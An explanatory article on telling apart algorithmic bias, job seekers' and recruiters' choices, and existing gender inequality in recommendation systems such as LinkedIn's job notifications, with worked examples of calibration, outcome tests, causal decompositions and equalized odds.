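# Telling algorithmic bias from user bias and social inequality in recommendation systems

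## How a recommendation becomes an outcome, and where a gender gap can enter

A recommendation system is software that selects or ranks items or people for a user, who then decides whether to act. LinkedIn uses separate systems to suggest people to connect with, order the posts in a member's feed, rank job seekers for recruiters, and notify job seekers of suitable new vacancies. Public employment services and commercial job boards run similar software.

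Women and men often get different jobs, contacts and audiences for their writing on platforms that use recommendation systems. The software may cause these differences, but users' choices and existing gender differences in education and career may also contribute. These causes are hard to separate, mostly because the software learns from its users.

### One job notification, step by step

InstaJob, the LinkedIn algorithm that notifies members about newly posted jobs, is a convenient example because two researchers who worked at the company published how an older version worked. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) describes roughly the following chain.

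The algorithm learns from past outcomes, each recorded as a single number called the label. The platform sets the label according to whether a member who got a notification applied for the job, and whether a recruiter then gave the application any attention. For InstaJob, the label is 0 if the member did not apply and 1 if the member applied and got a recruiter's attention. If the member applied and got none, the label is α, a number between 0 and 1 that LinkedIn keeps secret.

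Other systems learn from other labels. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer LinkedIn model that learns from a label of 1 for "applied" and 0 for everything else, on the reasoning that a click may show only passing interest. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recommends job seekers to its recruiters but never finds out who gets hired. It trains its algorithm on the feedback that people give after a recruiter contacts them about a job, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026). About 71% of the 1.3 million people contacted in that paper's data gave no feedback.

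From the labels, a model learns which features of a member and a job tend to go with a high value. For a new pairing it then produces a score, its prediction of the objective. The objective is the outcome, or mix of outcomes, that the algorithm's builders want it to predict or maximise. In symbols, the score for pairing $i$ is

$$s_i = E[Y_i \mid X_i],$$

where $Y_i$ is the objective and $X_i$ the features. Suppose α were 0.4, and the model gave a member a 10% chance of applying without getting a recruiter's attention and a 6% chance of applying and getting it. The score would be 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.10.

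InstaJob notifies members about a job if their score is above a threshold that is the same for everyone. Members who aren't notified can still find the job by searching. LinkedIn's "People You May Know" instead ranks possible contacts from highest score to lowest. Those lower on the list benefit less because many people stop scrolling before reaching them.

The viewer is the user who sees a recommendation, and the candidate is the person or item under consideration. In a recruiter's search, the recruiter is the viewer and the job seekers are the candidates. With a job notification, the job seeker fills both roles, first as a candidate to receive it and then as the viewer who decides how to respond.

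The platform controls everything up to this point, including who gets an opportunity, meaning a notification or a place in the list. The outcome, which the platform cannot guarantee, is what people do afterwards: whether the job seeker applies and whether the recruiter follows up.

In these systems, a "better qualified" candidate is one who is more likely to produce a high value of the objective. By this definition, an excellent engineer who ignores InstaJob's notifications is poorly qualified. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), a LinkedIn team, acknowledge a more worrying case. If a group has rarely used the platform, its members will get scores near zero, so a highly capable member may never appear in anyone's recommendations.

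Finally, the new outcomes go back into the records. The job seeker and the recruiter therefore each appear in the chain twice, as a source of training data and as someone who acts on the recommendation.

### Where a gap can enter

Some of the gap exists before anyone uses the system. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites a study of American graduates in which differences in the tasks women and men had done at work, especially high-skilled work with information, accounted for about 35% of the gender wage gap within ten years of college. If a recommendation system uses work histories, its recommendations will reflect such differences even if it makes no errors. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues give the example of a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women are 20% of the people with the relevant skills, an accurate algorithm will return roughly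 that ratio.

Users then choose how to act on what they see, and among job seekers the gender differences in these choices can be large. Fluchtmann, Glenny and colleagues (2024), in *The Gender Application Gap*, used records of job applications by everyone receiving unemployment insurance in Denmark. Women and men with similar recorded characteristics applied for different kinds of job, and these differences could account for more than 70% of the residual wage gap, the part that other measured characteristics leave unexplained. *The Broken Rung* (2024) finds something similar in applications for promotion through an internal job portal. Women were 27.4% less likely than men to apply, but those who did were 45.1% more likely than male applicants to get the job. The effort of applying does not explain women's lower application rate, since an application took under five minutes and women applied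 for sideways moves as readily as men.

It is less clear why women hold back. Yu and Saint-Jacques call it self-censoring and cite a magazine article about the well-known claim that men apply when they meet 60% of a job's requirements and women only when they meet 100%. That claim is weak support because Salwender and Stahlberg (2024), in *Do women only apply when they are 100% qualified*, traced it to a speculative comment not based on data, and their four studies found no robust gender difference in willingness to apply at a given level of fit.

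There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that qualified women sometimes hold back from applying. Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2021), in *When to Apply?*, invited 1,083 freelancers on the platform Upwork to apply for either a $70 job or a harder one paying $150. Among people whose test scores met the bar for the harder job, 6% of women applied for it when the advert described the requirements vaguely, and 29% did when it invited anyone with a stated score to apply. Men's rate stayed between 19% and 23% whatever the wording. Only about 100 women met the bar, and they were split across three versions of the advert, so 6% is about two people. The researchers' separate online experiment found no significant gap in applications, and the later journal version, *Whether to Apply*, confines the claim to male-typed fields. How much qualified women hold back seems to depend heavily on the setting.

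A gender gap can also enter through recruiters' choices. *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms* (Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler, 2021) tracked recruiters' searches on the Swiss public employment service's website, adjusting for everything recruiters could see about a job seeker. In male-dominated occupations, recruiters contacted women 7% less often than comparable men. In female-dominated occupations, they contacted men less often than comparable women.

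The algorithm can also add to a gap in at least three ways. The most obvious is error. If most of the training data comes from men, the model may learn patterns that fit men and apply them to women, whom they fit less well. Another is the use of proxies, which are features that carry information about gender. Proxies remain even when the gender field is deleted. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe a model without that field in which gender still affects the prediction through a person's industry. A proxy may even make the score more accurate, by helping the model predict that women will apply less.

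The choice of objective is the subtlest of the three, because it can produce a gap with no error anywhere. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, ran two randomised experiments with the French public employment service, comparing algorithms built for different objectives. They argue that a vacancy's value to a job seeker depends both on how much the person would like the job and on the chance that an application succeeds, so that ranking by predicted clicks, applications or hires alone will generally miss what serves the job seeker best. (In their data, ranking by predicted applications missed by only a modest amount.)

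Their concern is job seekers' welfare, but the point also applies to gender. Lochner and Merkl's *Gender-Specific Application Behavior, Matching, and the Residual Gender Earnings Gap* found that women in Germany were much less likely than men to apply for jobs at high-wage firms that demanded a lot of flexibility, but just as likely to get the job once they applied. An algorithm that accurately predicted applications would tend to give women lower scores for those jobs, while one that accurately predicted whether an applicant gets hired would not. The platform's designers decide which of the two the algorithm predicts. Yu and Saint-Jacques leave that decision out of their definition of algorithmic bias, because they judge an algorithm only against the objective it has.

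### Two ways to measure a gap

The simplest measure is the ratio of selection rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{man})}.$$

Suppose an algorithm considers 1,000 women and 1,000 men for a job notification and sends it to 150 of the women and 200 of the men. The rates are 15% for women and 20% for men, a ratio of 0.75. People often compare this ratio with the "80% rule", a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Kaya and Bogers use the rule only for illustration and caution that it may not suit Europe. Its standing in the United States is also in doubt. The US Justice Department concluded in 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on unequal hiring outcomes violate the Constitution, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that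 the commission's plan to rescind them had gone to the White House for review.

The same arithmetic applies to the later steps. Suppose 20% of the notified women and 25% of the notified men apply, giving 30 women and 50 men. If recruiters respond to 40% of each group, 12 women and 20 men get a response. The overall ratio of women to men is then 0.6, the product of 0.75 at the notification, 0.8 at the application and 1 at the recruiter's response.

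The algorithm and the job seekers can each affect both numbers, so the 0.75 cannot be assigned only to the algorithm or the 0.8 only to the job seekers. If the model learned from records in which women applied less often, the 0.75 already reflects the choices of earlier job seekers. If the algorithm picks worse-fitting jobs for women than for men, part of the 0.8 comes from the algorithm, since people ignore notifications about jobs that do not suit them.

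Calibration between groups, also called predictive parity, means that women and men with the same score go on to have the same average outcome. In *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2022) describe it as requiring that a score have the same interpretation whichever group a person belongs to.

Suppose an algorithm scores people only on how likely they are to apply, and notifies those who score at least 0.20. Among people right at that threshold, 500 women and 500 men get the notification. If 100 of each apply, the score is calibrated at that point, but if 130 women and 100 men apply, it underrates women. If it underrates women by the same proportion just below the threshold, a woman with a score of 0.18 would have about a 23% chance of applying and get no notification, while a man with a score of 0.20 and a 20% chance would get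 one. Correcting the scores would send more notifications to women and produce more applications from the same number of messages.

The two measures can easily disagree. In the recruiter's search that returned 80 men and 20 women, the scores may still be perfectly calibrated. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues make calibration LinkedIn's default standard for algorithms that allocate scarce opportunities, and they admit that it may only preserve the status quo. They call this a "conscious choice" and leave the remaining inequality to other parts of the product, such as alerts to recruiters when women are underrepresented in their search.

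### Why people want the separation

Telling the causes of a gender gap apart matters largely because they need different remedies. If the scores underrate women, engineers can correct the scores. Yu and Saint-Jacques argue that this won't help with a job seeker who holds back or a recruiter who prefers men, because sending or withholding a notification doesn't change either person's inclinations. They suggest showing the job seeker messages such as "you are in the top 10% of applicants" and giving the recruiter a page layout that draws attention to experience and away from names and photographs. Neither change would correct a faulty score.

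Yu and Saint-Jacques observe that people often use measurements of algorithmic bias to assign fault to a platform, so they want a measure that includes only what the algorithm added. There are several competing definitions of the algorithm's share, and the choice between them matters in disputes such as the one in 2025, when users accused LinkedIn of giving women's posts less reach. Yu and Saint-Jacques's definition, which LinkedIn's own staff developed, does not fault the algorithm for a gap it learned accurately from users' past behaviour.

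If most of a gap arises after the notification arrives, improving the algorithm will leave most of it in place, even if the scores become perfect. But the platform may still be able to reduce that part of the gap. In the Upwork experiment, the freelancers' skills and the pay on offer were the same in every version of the advert, and one sentence about the test score seems to have prompted more qualified women to apply.

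## Four definitions of the algorithm's share of a gap

There are at least four ways to define the algorithm's share of a gender gap, and people who apply different ones to the same records can disagree about whether the algorithm has any share. Each definition compares the actual result with something different: accurate scores, a world without the algorithm, an algorithm that ignores gender, or full equality between women and men.

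### A worked example

Suppose a platform has 1,000 women and 1,000 men as members, and an employer posts a job. Of these members, 300 women and 500 men are suited to the job, meaning they have the skills it requires. The algorithm notifies 120 of the suited women and 250 of the suited men. Of those notified, 60 women and 150 men apply, and for simplicity, nobody else does. Recruiters give attention to 18 of the women who applied and 60 of the men.

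| Step | Women | Men | Women's rate | Men's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the job | 300 | 500 | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Notified, if suited | 120 | 250 | 40% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Applied, if notified | 60 | 150 | 50% | 60% | 0.83 |
| Got a recruiter's attention, if applied | 18 | 60 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

The four ratios multiply to 0.30, which is also 18 divided by 60. The ratio at the notification step is not simply the algorithm's share, because the table doesn't show why suited women got fewer notifications or what would have happened without notifications.

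### Error against the objective

For Yu and Saint-Jacques, a recommendation algorithm is biased against a group only if it under-predicts that group's outcomes relative to another's and misallocates opportunities as a result. In the example, the algorithm's share of the gap is therefore zero if the marginal candidates, those who only just qualified for a notification, produce the same average value of the objective whether they are women or men.

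This can be true even though suited women got fewer notifications than suited men. The score predicts the objective, not skill. Women in the example were less likely to apply and less likely to get a response, so a perfectly accurate algorithm could well notify fewer of them.

Yu and Saint-Jacques want a measure that isn't affected by group differences in preferences or qualifications, which rules out comparing average outcomes. If α is 0.4, as in the earlier InstaJob illustration, the average outcome among those notified is 0.29 for women and 0.38 for men. These averages include people far above the threshold, so they don't show whether the threshold was higher or lower for women.

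If women at the threshold did better than men, the algorithm's share would be the change produced when engineers corrected the scores and kept the number of notifications fixed. Suppose the correction moved ten notifications from suited men to suited women, giving 130 and 240. The ratio at that step would rise from 0.80 to 0.90. That increase would be the algorithm's share, which would exclude the remaining distance to 1.

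This definition is attractive because nobody has to work out which jobs women would want in a fairer society. Its weakness is that it takes the algorithm's objective as given. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, cite a commercial health algorithm that produced racial disparities because its builders had it predict the cost of people's care instead of their health. Accurate predictions of cost would not have solved that problem.

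Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, therefore include more. They write $D(v)$ for the difference in the average of any quantity $v$ between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. In slightly simplified notation, they split the gap in scores as follows:

$$D(s) = D(f) + [D(g)-D(f)] + [D(h)-D(g)] + [D(s)-D(h)].$$

$f$ is a person's true productivity, $g$ is the objective the designers chose, $h$ is the prediction of $g$ that the chosen inputs would allow, and $s$ is the score that training produced. The first term is structural disadvantage. The others are the biases from the choice of objective, the choice of inputs and the training procedure.

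Suppose the gap between men and women is 0.05 in true productivity, 0.12 in the objective (because women apply less), 0.14 in the prediction from the inputs and 0.13 in the final scores. Kleinberg and colleagues would count 0.08 of the 0.13 as algorithmic bias. If only errors against the objective count, the figure is 0.01, the difference between the gap in the final scores and the gap in the objective. The two figures differ by 0.07 because choosing to predict applications rather than productivity widened the gap from 0.05 to 0.12.

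However, the wider accounting requires a measure of true productivity, which platforms rarely have. An employer may know how much each salesperson sells, but a platform seldom learns whether a job it recommended was good for the person who took it.

### Change against a baseline

Another definition compares the gap with the one that would exist without the algorithm, rather than comparing the scores with accurate ones. Suppose members had to find the job by searching, and 12 women and 30 men got a recruiter's attention. The ratio of women to men would be 0.40. With the algorithm it is 0.30, so the algorithm widened the gap. If 8 women and 40 men had got attention through search instead, the ratio would be 0.20, and the same algorithm would have narrowed the gap.

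In the first case, the algorithm also raised the number of women who got attention, from 12 to 18. Whether it harmed women depends on whether one cares about how many got attention or about their position relative to men.

The economists Cowgill and Tucker favour comparisons of this kind. They point out that a test of marginal outcomes applies an absolute standard, so a procedure can fail it and still be less biased than whoever or whatever would otherwise make the decision. *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* similarly argues that any evaluation must include a counterfactual analysis of the effects on people's well-being. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) also recommends judging algorithms by their consequences, on the grounds that enforcing formal fairness criteria can often do more harm than good.

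In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm that favoured men for technical jobs. Cowgill and Tucker complain that the company reportedly went back to human screeners, whom many studies have also found to be biased. An algorithm that has learned from managers' past decisions may be very biased by an absolute standard but no more biased than those managers.

Critics say that this sets a low bar because it encourages firms to improve slightly on biased humans, take credit and stop. Cowgill and Tucker reply that most of the cost of an algorithm comes with its first version, which makes further improvements cheap. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't show that firms have kept improving their algorithms.

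The algorithm's share also depends on the choice of baseline. The baseline could be human recruiters, last year's model, a list in date order, or the platform's own search function, which usually runs on a ranking algorithm too. If the baseline gets better or worse, the algorithm's share can change even though the algorithm hasn't.

In *Fairness in job recommendations*, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) worked with the French public employment service to audit an algorithm that had learned from past hires. The service was not using it to send recommendations, so, unusually, the algorithm had not influenced the baseline of job seekers' actual applications and hires. The jobs it ranked top for women paid 2.3% less on average than those it ranked top for men, and had 2.9 fewer weekly hours. The researchers concluded that the algorithm reflected existing gaps in hires and applications but did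 not widen them. By this definition, the algorithm's share was roughly zero, although the comparison can't show how people would have reacted to its recommendations.

### The causal path through the algorithm

The third definition gives the algorithm whatever part of the gap would vanish if its own step ignored gender and everything else stayed the same. In the example, suppose suited women got notifications at the men's rate of 50%. Then 150 women would hear about the job, 75 would apply, and 22 or 23 would get a recruiter's attention. The overall ratio would rise from 0.30 to 0.375, and the difference is the algorithm's share. (This assumes that the extra 30 women behave like the first 120. If the algorithm had already picked the women most likely to respond, the true rise would be smaller.)

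"Ignoring gender" is harder to pin down than it sounds, since gender can affect a recommendation along several routes. Researchers on causal fairness distinguish three kinds of effect:

- A direct effect is the change in the result if the person's gender were different and everything else about them stayed the same. An algorithm that marks down a profile because it belongs to a woman has one.
- An indirect effect runs through something that gender influences, such as a person's industry or work history.
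- A spurious effect arises when gender merely goes along with something else that matters. If the women on a platform happen to be younger than the men, an algorithm that favours older members will produce a gap that gender did not cause.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use a decomposition that splits the whole gap into these parts. With $x_0$ for women, $x_1$ for men and $W$ for work history, and with the signs arranged so that the parts simply add, it is

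$$
\begin{aligned}
P(y\mid x_1)-P(y\mid x_0) ={}& \underbrace{P(y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}\mid x_0)-P(y_{x_0}\mid x_0)}_{\text{direct}}\\
&+\underbrace{P(y_{x_1}\mid x_0)-P(y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}\mid x_0)}_{\text{indirect}}\\
&+\underbrace{P(y_{x_1}\mid x_1)-P(y_{x_1}\mid x_0)}_{\text{spurious}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is how much the gap would change if the algorithm treated the women as men but their work histories stayed the same. The second is how much more it would change if they also had the work histories they would have had as men. The third is the gap that would remain between them and the real men, which must come from other differences between the groups.

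The parts of a gap can partly cancel out, so a small overall gap can hide large effects. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from American health data, in which differences in education, income, weight and exercise raised a minority group's diabetes rate by 2.7 percentage points, while its younger age lowered the rate by 5.2.

Calculating these effects takes assumptions as well as data. *Fair Enough?* (2023) warns that the more finely researchers try to measure them, down to the level of individuals, the less likely observational data alone will be enough. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) also raises the philosophical objection that it may not be coherent to imagine the same person with a different gender.

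Someone also has to decide which routes count toward the algorithm's share. The calculation of 0.375 compares suited women with suited men, so differences in skills count as a legitimate reason for different treatment. Bied and colleagues made a related choice in the French audit by comparing women and men with similar qualifications and stated search criteria, such as desired wage and location. The gaps shrank, but women's recommended jobs still matched their criteria slightly less well than men's matched theirs, by 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bied and colleagues don't treat this as a causal effect of gender, but the algorithm seems to have treated similar women and men a little differently, even though it added nothing to the gaps in hires.

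Plecko and Bareinboim's main contribution is an analysis of how a threshold turns a score into a yes-or-no decision. They show that, under their assumptions, the best possible score reproduces the direct, indirect and spurious effects already in the real outcomes, so any further gap in the decisions comes from applying the threshold.

Their example is a company whose managers used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. The new algorithm's only information about applicants is their gender, so it correctly gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it will hire all the men and none of the women. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. The managers' decisions account for 2 of those points, and the threshold adds the other 98.

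In this example, the algorithm's share of the gap depends heavily on the definition. It is zero if only errors against the objective count, since the scores contain no error, but 98 points if the baseline is human hiring. Real scores depend on far more than gender, so the jump would normally be much smaller, and a threshold can also shrink a gap. But InstaJob and many similar systems use a threshold, and checking the accuracy of their scores won't detect this kind of amplification.

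Permission to pass on a difference need not include permission to amplify it, and Plecko and Bareinboim think regulators should say explicitly whether it does. They propose two versions of "business necessity", the American legal doctrine that can excuse a practice with unequal effects. The weak version would let a company's decisions reflect an existing difference but not amplify it, while the strong version would allow both.

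### Everything the recommendations pass on

The broadest definition attributes to the algorithm the whole difference in the opportunities it distributes, whatever the cause. In the example, the ratio of notifications is 120 to 250, or 0.48. This is the 0.80 from the notification step multiplied by the 0.60 from the difference in suitability, which this definition also counts as part of the algorithm's share.

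Birhane's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) defines the term broadly, to include disparate outcomes from algorithmic systems along lines such as race and gender, as well as inaccurate or discriminatory ones. The reasoning is that a woman who sees only badly paid jobs is worse off whether the cause is a faulty model or an unequal labour market, and that the platform can show her something else.

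Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) put this into practice in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, using a job recommender trained on the text of 12 million vacancies and 900,000 CVs. It recommended jobs with significantly lower salaries to women. They then used adversarial training, in which one network tries to detect gender in the data that another produces, until little trace of gender remains. This eliminated the salary gap in the recommendations. They didn't first ask how much of the gap the recommender had created, because they aimed to reduce the existing wage gap.

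Removing everything may make the recommendations worse. When Bied and colleagues used a similar technique on the French algorithm, it became less accurate at identifying the jobs that people went on to get, and accuracy fell more for women. They interpreted this as reduced access to employment. That may overstate the harm, because they measured accuracy against past hires. If those hires were biased, an algorithm that departs from them will look less accurate. But some of the lost recommendations were presumably for jobs that women wanted, perhaps because they were close to home.

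### Why the shares need not add up

The algorithm's, job seekers' and recruiters' shares of the gap generally don't add up to 100%, partly because the effect of equalising one stage depends on whether the others are already equal. In the example, 42 fewer women than men get a recruiter's attention. Equalising only the notification rate closes that gap by 4.5 women. If suitability, applications and recruiters' responses were already equal, 48 women and 60 men would get a recruiter's attention, and equalising the notification rate would close the gap by 12.

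Taking logarithms avoids this problem, because it turns the product of the four ratios into a sum. On that scale, suitability accounts for 42% of the gap, notifications for 19%, applications for 15% and recruiters for 24%. This method still assumes that each step is independent of the others, which is wrong if the algorithm and its users react to each other.

Suppose better wording raises women's application rate to the men's 60%. With notifications unchanged, 72 women apply and about 22 get attention, a gain of 3.6. But the algorithm learns from applications, and if retraining raises the notification rate for suited women to 50%, 150 hear about the job, 90 apply and 27 get attention, a gain of 9. Equalising notifications without any change in women's behaviour gains 4.5. The job seekers' share is therefore 9 and the algorithm's is 4.5, but equalising both gains only 9. The two shares overlap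 by 4.5, and any rule for dividing that overlap is a convention.

### Matching remedies to causes

Yu and Saint-Jacques set out their argument that different causes need different remedies as a table. In outline:

| Source of bias | Correcting the scores | Changing the product |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm underestimates one group's outcomes | Works, by changing who gets recommendations | Does not work, because the scores stay wrong |
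| Job seekers hold back from applying | Does not work | May work: tell applicants how they rank |
| Recruiters prefer one group | Does not work | May work: draw attention to education and experience |

LinkedIn has built a similar division into its organisation, which Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues summarise as "AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity". The engineers who build the models are responsible for equal AI treatment. This requires them to meet the calibration standard for scarce opportunities and a minimum standard for every group in other services, such as the list of jobs a member sees. Product equity covers attempts to make results more equal, such as hiding candidates' names and photographs from recruiters.

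One reason for the split is that engineers can't be expected to know the social context of every product, so they shouldn't decide how to trade off equal treatment against equal results. Another is that an intervention built into a model may stay in effect long after people have forgotten why it was added.

The line between the two halves depends on a change's purpose, not its technique. LinkedIn's team suggest that the software could use a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to show members who may be qualified but whom it has too little data on. If those members do well, their results go into the training data and the algorithm starts recommending them without this intervention. This changes what the algorithm does, but the team class it as product equity because it aims at more equal results.

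Equal AI treatment can also conflict with the idea that an algorithm should ignore gender. LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" feature, which suggests other profiles to someone viewing one, underrated women. The best method that did not use gender reduced the calibration gap only from 13.3% to 10.7%, while adjusting the scores separately for women and men removed it in offline tests. This adjustment corrects an error relative to the algorithm's objective by giving gender a direct effect on the score, which some causal definitions forbid.

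### Can rescoring reduce human bias?

Yu and Saint-Jacques base the two "does not work" entries for correcting the scores on reasoning and don't report an experiment on them. They define human bias narrowly, as bias in how people choose among the options in front of them. On that definition, the claim is plausible for a recruiter who simply dislikes hiring women, since a different list of candidates gives that recruiter no reason to change.

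It is less plausible when the bias comes from a mistaken belief. Cowgill and Tucker describe economic models in which people keep wrong beliefs about things they have rarely tried, such as hiring an unusual candidate. If new scores lead a recruiter to see more women, the recruiter may hire some and learn from the result. In other models, employers expect little from a group, so its members have less reason to acquire skills, and the low expectations come true. More opportunities could weaken that cycle. These possibilities are theoretical, but they show that "does not work" can't hold in every case.

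There is also some evidence that an algorithm's rating can change what people decide. Cowgill and Tucker report that when human screeners couldn't see an algorithm's results, they rejected about 30% of the job candidates it had approved, but they rejected almost none when they could. If the algorithm rates women more fairly than the screeners do, this deference will reduce the effect of the screeners' bias. It will also spread the algorithm's errors. A place in a list of recommendations is a weaker signal than an explicit approval, so the effect on LinkedIn could be much smaller.

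Reallocating notifications can limit the damage that biased people do, even if nobody's attitude changes. Suppose the 60 women in the example had instead been notified of, and applied for, a similar job whose recruiters respond to 40% of applicants of either gender. Then 24 of them would have got attention instead of 18, because fewer women would have applied to the biased recruiters.

LinkedIn's rescoring test shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. When Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues tried the corrected scores for "People Also Viewed" on live users, actions on the recommended profiles rose by 2%. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and replied to messages slightly less often. But the new scores also changed who saw whom, so the acceptance rate may have risen because the matches were better, not because anyone's inclinations changed. The team add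 that the comparison is approximate because users in the two arms of the test could affect each other.

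## Tests on platform records: do equal scores lead to equal outcomes?

Platforms record the scores their algorithms give and what people do afterwards, so they can check whether women and men with the same score had the same outcomes. LinkedIn's researchers have published three such checks, which found that the company's job notifications favoured women but its suggestions of contacts and profiles disadvantaged them.

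These checks all measure error against the algorithm's own objective, which is the narrowest definition of the algorithm's share. Economists developed the method to detect prejudice in employers and lenders.

### Becker's outcome test

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker studied employers who dislike hiring members of some group regardless of their ability. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. In statistical discrimination, the employer uses group membership as a clue to ability but has no such dislike.

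Hiring rates alone can't reveal a taste for discrimination. If an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the men may have shown skills in interviews that an outside auditor can't see. Becker proposed looking at what happens after the decision. As Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) explain in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, he saw that acting on a prejudice leads to worse results, and that a biased decision-maker behaves as if willing to accept them. An employer who turns away good women to hire weaker men loses output. Becker later gave the example of a bank whose loans to black borrowers earn more than its loans to white borrowers, which suggests that the bank holds black applicants to a stricter standard.

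The outcome test therefore compares how people from each group perform after getting the opportunity. An auditor doesn't need to know what made anyone qualified. This suits platforms, which often can't reconstruct the features an algorithm used months ago but usually store outcomes to train the next model.

According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), the test detects bias but not statistical discrimination. An algorithm that uses a proxy for gender to predict outcomes accurately will therefore pass.

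### Why averages mislead

Yu and Saint-Jacques use a toy example to show why the test fails when it compares the average outcomes of everyone selected from each group. An employer hires anyone whose true qualification, meaning the chance of doing well in the job, is at least 0.6. The bar is the same for two equally large groups, O and X. The table gives the number of people hired at each level of qualification under two different distributions for group X.

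| True qualification | O hired | X hired | X hired, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Average outcome | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The employer is fair throughout, yet the X hires do better on average than the O hires (0.78 versus 0.75). An auditor comparing these averages might conclude that the employer demands more of group X. When more of the X candidates are highly qualified, the difference grows from 0.03 to 0.08, although the hiring rule stays the same.

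This is the problem of infra-marginality. Averages include people far above the hiring threshold, whose results depend on how qualified the group is and don't help an auditor locate the threshold. An auditor can locate it from the outcomes of the marginal candidates, those who were only just hired. In both versions of the example, their average outcome is 0.6 in each group. If the employer instead hired O candidates from 0.4 upwards and X candidates only from 0.8, the double standard would show up as marginal outcomes of 0.4 for O and 0.8 for X.

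Averages can also hide bias. Equal precision, a common fairness measure, requires the same proportion of selected people to succeed in each group, which means comparing averages. Yu and Saint-Jacques describe an algorithm that scores group O correctly but subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone in group X, then selects those who score at least 0.6. It rejects an X candidate with a true qualification of 0.6 but selects an equally qualified O candidate. Suppose the selected X candidates are three people at 0.8 and three at 1.0, and the selected O candidates are one at 0.6, one at 0.8 and four at 1.0. Precision is 0.9 in both groups, so the algorithm would pass this test despite its bias against group X.

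### From the hiring bar to the score

With a human employer, the hard part is working out who only just got hired. An algorithm with a threshold makes this easy, because the marginal candidates are those whose scores are just above it. Few people score exactly at the threshold, so auditors take everyone in a narrow band. If the threshold is $\bar S$ and the width of the band is $w$, the marginal group is

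$$M=\{i:\bar S\le s_i\le \bar S+w\},$$

and the null hypothesis, the claim that an auditor tries to reject, is

$$H_0:\;E[Y_i\mid i\in M,\ \text{woman}]=E[Y_i\mid i\in M,\ \text{man}].$$

The band can't extend below the threshold because nobody knows how people who got no notification would have responded to one.

A ranking has no single threshold. A small change in score can move a candidate up or down one place at any point in the list, so every score is a margin. The null hypothesis then becomes calibration at every score that occurs in both groups:

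$$H_0:\;E[Y_i\mid s_i=s,\ \text{woman}]=E[Y_i\mid s_i=s,\ \text{man}]\quad\text{for all } s.$$

In practice, Yu and Saint-Jacques divide the scores into ten equal-sized bands, or deciles, and run a regression within each:

$$Y_i=a+\beta_1\,\text{Male}_i+\beta_2\,\text{Unknown}_i+\gamma s_i+u_i.$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average difference in outcome between men and women in the band, $\beta_2$ is the same for members whose gender LinkedIn doesn't know, and $u_i$ is everything left over. The term $\gamma s_i$ adjusts for differences in score within the band. If scores in the lowest band run from 0.20 to 0.23 and men cluster near the top, men will do better than women even if the scores are perfectly accurate. A narrower band would reduce this problem but contain fewer people, making real differences harder to detect.

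### Why not equalized odds?

Equalized odds, another popular measure, reverses the comparison that calibration makes by requiring that women's and men's scores follow the same distribution among people with the same outcome. The two measures can't both hold except in special cases, so a company has to choose between them. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues note that Meta's published approach also builds on predictive parity, while Google's is designed to close gaps in false positive rates, which is closer to equalized odds.

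Yu and Saint-Jacques reject equalized odds, as they do equal precision, because it doesn't separate the algorithm's errors from differences between the groups. Suppose an algorithm scores everyone accurately, and viewers send a connection request to every candidate whose qualification is at least 0.6. With the first set of numbers in the hiring example, 5 of the 12 X candidates who got a request would have a score of 0.8, but only 1 of the 4 O candidates would. These score distributions differ, so the algorithm violates equalized odds despite making no errors.

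They also offer an example of a biased algorithm that they say satisfies equalized odds, but it doesn't. The algorithm scores group O accurately and reverses the scores of group X, so that X's best candidates come last. The chance that a viewer sends a candidate a request equals the candidate's true qualification. The O candidates who get requests will therefore tend to have high scores, and the X candidates who get them will tend to have low ones. This violates equalized odds, so the measure would detect the bias.

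Their conclusion still holds, as a different example shows. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men would accept a connection request. Within each gender, an algorithm gives a high score to 80% of those who would accept and 20% of those who wouldn't, so it satisfies equalized odds. Of the 50 women with high scores, 40 (80%) would accept. Of the 35 men with high scores, 20 (57%) would accept. The algorithm underrates women, because women with high scores are more likely to accept than men with the same score.

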